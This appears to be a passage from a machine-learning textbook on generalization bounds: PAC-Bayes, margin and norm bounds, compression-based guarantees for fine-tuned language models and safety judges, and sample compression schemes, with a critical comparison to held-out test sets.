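A file can store only rounded model weights, and the Occam bound is infinite for any rule assigned weight zero. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid both problems by using distributions over rules. We fix the prior P before seeing the data, and the learner chooses the posterior Q afterwards. Despite its name, Q need not come from Bayes' theorem.

To label a new papaya, the learner draws a rule at random from Q. Let L(Q) and L̂(Q) be the true and empirical errors averaged over such draws. The divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over rules drawn from Q. It is zero when Q equals P and large when Q concentrates on rules that are rare under P. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

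L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ).

The proof replaces the union bound with a change of distribution:

1. For one fixed rule, the expectation of exp(n·kl(L̂(h)‖L(h))) over random samples is at most 2√n.
2. Average this exponential over rules drawn from P. Since P doesn't depend on the sample, the expectation is still at most 2√n. By Markov's inequality, the average is at most 2√n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ.
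3. For any function f of the rule, Jensen's inequality shows that the average of f under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under P. Take f = n·kl(L̂(h)‖L(h)).
4. Since kl(q‖μ) ≥ 2(μ − q)², this limits the average squared gap under Q, and therefore the average gap.

If Q puts all its probability on a single rule h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), and the bound becomes the Occam bound with a slightly larger logarithm. Q can also be spread over many rules. Suppose softness runs from 0 to 1, P is uniform over all thresholds, and the learner chooses Q uniform over an interval of width 0.01. Each threshold has probability zero under P, yet the divergence is only ln 100, or about 4.6. For 10,000 papayas and δ = 0.05, the allowance is 2.5 points.

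For a network, P might be a normal distribution with standard deviation s centred on each weight's starting value, and Q the same distribution centred on its trained value. A weight that moved by m then adds m²/(2s²) to the divergence. A larger s reduces this term, but the training error stays low only if the network tolerates noise of that size. So the bound is tighter for networks whose weights don't have to be precise.

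Dziugaite and Roy (2017) used this to compute the first informative bound for a modern network, in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*. They trained a network of about 471,000 weights in the usual way on 55,000 images, to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. They then adjusted the centre and spread of Q by gradient descent to reduce the bound. The randomised network had a test error of 3.4% and a bound of 16.1%. With random labels, the bound was above 100%.

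### Margins and norms

Margin bounds depend on how clearly the chosen rule separates the training examples. Suppose a linear rule has a weight vector of length 1 and all inputs have length at most 1. Its margin on an example is the example's distance from the boundary, negative if the rule misclassifies it. If we fix a margin γ in advance, the true error is at most the share of training examples with a margin below γ, plus 2/(γ√n) and the usual term for δ. The bound doesn't depend on the number of input coordinates. For γ = 0.1 and 10,000 examples, the last two terms add about 21 percentage points.

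The usual extension to deep networks multiplies this term by the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input. With ten layers that can each stretch by a factor of 3, the product is 59,049. Few real inputs are stretched by the maximum in every layer, so the margins usually don't grow enough to cancel the product. Making up for all of it with data alone would take 3.5 billion times as many examples. Zhu and colleagues say these bounds are often vacuous for practical networks because the stretching factors are large.

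### Small changes to large models

Several recent bounds for language models cover a small change to a model that someone else trained. Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and rewards the model if it is correct. They first trained a "teacher" without limiting its size, then trained a "student" to imitate it by adjusting only 3,984 numbers, each rounded to one of five levels. The bound permits this two-step training because it depends on the final file, not on how the learner found it.

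Each token (a word or piece of a word) in a response depends on the ones before it, so the bound treats the prompts as the independent examples and each whole response as one outcome, right or wrong. The model also picks its tokens at random, which Zhu and colleagues describe as noise drawn in advance. At each step they add independent noise from a particular distribution to every token's score and take the token with the highest total, which gives exactly the same probabilities as ordinary sampling. The response is then a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the weights, so Hoeffding's inequality applies.

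They estimated accuracy from 4,096 prompts with 64 responses each, which adds 2.2 points to the allowance. In total, the guaranteed accuracy is about 6 points below the measured accuracy for database queries, 8 for programming and general knowledge, and 11 for mathematics. In all four areas, it is 9 to 51 points above the original model's measured accuracy.

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, made the change smaller still. A judge here is a language model that decides whether another model's response to a prompt is safe. They adapted existing judges with 0.6 to 8 billion weights to four labelled datasets. In their most compact version, an 8-billion-weight judge has one adjustable number for each of its 32 layers. At two bits per number, with one 16-bit scale shared by all layers, the change takes 80 bits plus a small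 overhead, compared with 576 bits if each layer had its own scale.

Each independent example is a prompt paired with a response, so dependence between tokens within a pair doesn't matter. But the guarantee holds only while the distribution of prompts and the model that writes the responses stay the same. Even a new system prompt for that model would void it.

The change can even be a written instruction. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) kept the weights of Gemini 2.0 Flash fixed and searched for a good instruction for detecting hate speech in online comments. Their prior is the probability that a language model assigns to the instruction's text, given a short description of the task. The instruction "Is this hate speech?" has a log-probability of −17.4, equivalent to 25 bits. A long instruction optimised for accuracy alone has a log-probability of −83.3,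 and its bound is above 100%.

| Object that the bound covers | Independent examples | Bound on the error | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised network, 471,000 weights (Dziugaite and Roy) | 55,000 images | 16.1% | 3.4% |
| Judge, 8 billion weights, 80-bit change (Lamb and colleagues) | 792 pairs | 38.2% | 14.3% |
| The same judge, 528-bit change | 300,567 pairs | 20.0% | 18.2% |
| Query writer, 4 billion weights, 7,987-bit change (Zhu and colleagues) | 2,544,390 questions | 6 points above measured | estimated on 4,096 questions |
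| Gemini 2.0 Flash with a four-word instruction (Madras and colleagues) | 150–300 comments | 46.8% | 11.2% |

The last bound has 90% confidence, and its sample size is unclear. Madras and colleagues state that they tested at most 160 comments per instruction, but their formula gives 61% for that many. The reported 46.8% corresponds to about 254 comments.

"Non-vacuous" can also be a very low standard. For one of the less compact changes, Lamb and colleagues report error bounds of 96% to more than 99% on the smallest collection. These bounds are non-vacuous because they are below 100%, but with two labels, guessing by coin toss gives an error of 50%.

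### A language model trained from scratch

When there is no earlier model to start from, the file has to describe everything training put into the weights. Until recently, the best bounds for large language models were based on rounding each weight to four bits, but the resulting file grows in proportion to the number of weights, however little the model has learned.

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, describe the training process instead:

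1. A student model generates candidate training texts from its own predictions, using random numbers from a known seed.
2. A teacher model, trained on real text, picks one candidate in such a way that the picked text has the teacher's distribution.
3. The file records only the number of the picked candidate. This takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits, which is small when the two models nearly agree.
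4. The student trains on the picked text, and the process repeats.

Anyone with the seed, the student's starting weights and the list of numbers can rerun the training and get the same student. The length of the file depends on how far the teacher's predictions diverged from the student's during training. For models trained on 20 tokens per weight, the file takes up roughly one bit per weight, and less as models grow. Qiu and colleagues calculate this length without producing the file, because searching for the right candidates would take time exponential in the divergence.

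The loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. It has no upper limit, so the bound applies to smoothed predictions, which mix in a small probability for every token. Let C be the length of the file, in units of ln 2 per bit, divided by the number of training tokens. For a vocabulary of V tokens, the allowance is about

C ln V + (Σ + √2)·√C,

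where Σ measures how much the loss varies. At one bit per weight and 20 tokens per weight, C is 0.035. With the 50,257 tokens of the GPT-2 vocabulary, the allowance is 0.64 plus 0.19Σ. At four bits per weight it is 2.0 plus 0.37Σ. For comparison, guessing all tokens with equal probability gives a loss of 10.8.

Successive tokens are far from independent, so Hoeffding's inequality for independent values doesn't apply. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) prove this bound with a martingale inequality instead. They take the difference between each token's loss and its expected loss given all the text before it. This difference averages zero whatever came before, and the proof can use this in place of independence. The resulting guarantee is narrower, because it covers only the average loss if we redrew each next token after the same preceding text. Extending it to new documents requires the further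 assumption that their contexts resemble the training text.

Among models trained on the same two billion tokens, larger models had both a lower bound and a lower test loss. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model with repeated passes over the same 100 million tokens, its training loss kept falling, but the bound was lowest after about one pass.

### Rebuilding a rule from a few papayas

A file can also contain some of the training examples. The learner from earlier draws the smallest rectangle around the tasty papayas in the sample. We can rebuild that rectangle from just the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest of these papayas, so four are enough whether the sample has 100 papayas or a million.

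This gives a bound because the other papayas act as a test set. If we choose any four positions in the sample in advance, the rectangle around the papayas in those positions doesn't depend on the other n − 4. If its true error exceeds ε, it therefore classifies all of those n − 4 correctly with probability less than (1 − ε)^(n−4). We then apply the union bound over all choices of at most four positions. For ε = δ = 0.05, 483 papayas are enough, compared with 351 for the argument with four strips and about 1,940 for the general bound for rules with no training errors.

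A sample compression scheme does this for a whole class. A compressor keeps at most k labelled examples and a few extra bits, and a reconstructor uses them to build a rule that labels the entire sample correctly. Neither k nor the limit on the number of extra bits may depend on n. Littlestone and Warmuth introduced the idea in 1986 and asked whether every class of finite VC dimension d has such a scheme. Floyd and Warmuth conjectured in 1995 that order d examples are enough. Moran and Yehudayoff found the first scheme for all such classes in 2016, but its size was exponential in d.

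In November 2026, Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes*, proved that order d² log² d examples and order d log² d extra bits are enough. The proof works as follows:

1. Arrange the rules in a fixed list. Keep w papayas from the sample and ignore their labels. These papayas divide the class into groups of rules that label them identically, and by Sauer's lemma there are at most (w + 1)ᵈ groups. Take the first rule on the list from each group as its representative.
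2. Suppose some weighted vote of the representatives gives the right label at least three quarters of the weight on every papaya in the sample. Start with equal weights, find the papaya on which the vote is worst, reduce the weight of the rules that are wrong about it, and repeat. After order d log d rounds, the average of these votes is right on the whole sample. The reconstructor can repeat the process from the labelled papayas used in each round.
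3. To find suitable papayas for step 1, add them in batches of order d log d while adjusting a distribution over the rules. Each batch increases the entropy of the distribution over groups by more than 1/128 of a bit, until one final, larger batch completes the set. The entropy can't exceed d log₂(w + 1), so order d log d batches are enough.

Cogentic, an AI system that coordinates several agents running on Gemini 4 Carbon, found the proof autonomously after receiving the conjecture without any hints. Its first scheme had a size of order d¹⁶, up to logarithms, and it improved this in stages to the final result, at a total cost of about $344. Warmuth and the other human authors then simplified the proof.

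The conjecture that order d examples are enough remains open. Some classes need at least d examples, and nobody knows of a class with two labels that needs more than d labelled ones. In the new scheme, only order d log d of the kept examples need their labels, so most of the excess comes from the unlabelled papayas in step 1. With infinitely many labels, some learnable classes have no scheme of bounded size.

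The result doesn't reduce the number of examples a learner needs, because other methods already achieve the optimal order d/ε. The constants are also large. For d = 3, the proof allows the compressor to keep more than 43 billion examples, although much smaller schemes exist for lines.

### Explaining or certifying

A bound can guarantee that a model will do well without explaining why. Qiu and colleagues make the best case for an explanation. If models generalise because they learn something simple, a good measure of simplicity should follow the test loss when the model size or the number of passes through the data changes. Their measure did so in both experiments, unlike the norm bounds that grew with the sample size while the test error fell.

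The evidence from judges is weaker. Lamb and colleagues found that the size of the change affects how tight the bound is much more than the size of the judge does. But their formula includes the number of bits in the change and not the number of weights in the judge, so much of this relationship follows from the formula. The changes with tighter bounds also had higher test error. On the largest collection, a standard method that needs 0.8 to 28 million bits had errors of about 14% and vacuous bounds, while the most compact changes had errors of 16% to 21% and bounds of 17% to 23%. The vacuous bounds don't explain the better judges' accuracy, but they don't show that the standard changes are complicated either, because those changes may have a much shorter description that nobody has found.

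A bound on a compressed model also doesn't cover the original model, which people would prefer to use. The student models of Zhu and colleagues, which the bounds do cover, kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. A bound for a small change to a model can't explain the original model's abilities, since it takes that model as given.

A held-out test set is the natural alternative for certifying a model's error. Lamb and colleagues compared their bounds with test-set bounds on their own data. Their bounds were tighter when very few examples were held out, by up to 27 points on the collection of 792 pairs. But once they held out about 10% of that collection, or 79 pairs, the test-set bound was tighter. Choosing between versions of a judge by the compression bound instead of by held-out error also raised the average test error from 20.9% to 21.7%.

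The comparison is more one-sided for the query writer. The final training runs for the teacher and the student each used 200 batches of 64 questions, together at most 25,600 of the 2.5 million, or about 1%. Testing the student on 4,096 of the unused questions would give a margin of 1.9 points instead of 6, and the same test would work for the more accurate teacher.

PAC-Bayes bounds can also use held-out data. A learner can train on one part of the sample, use the result as the prior, and compute the bound on the rest. The closer the final posterior is to that prior, the smaller the divergence between them. If the learner makes no further changes, the divergence is zero and the bound is essentially a test-set bound.
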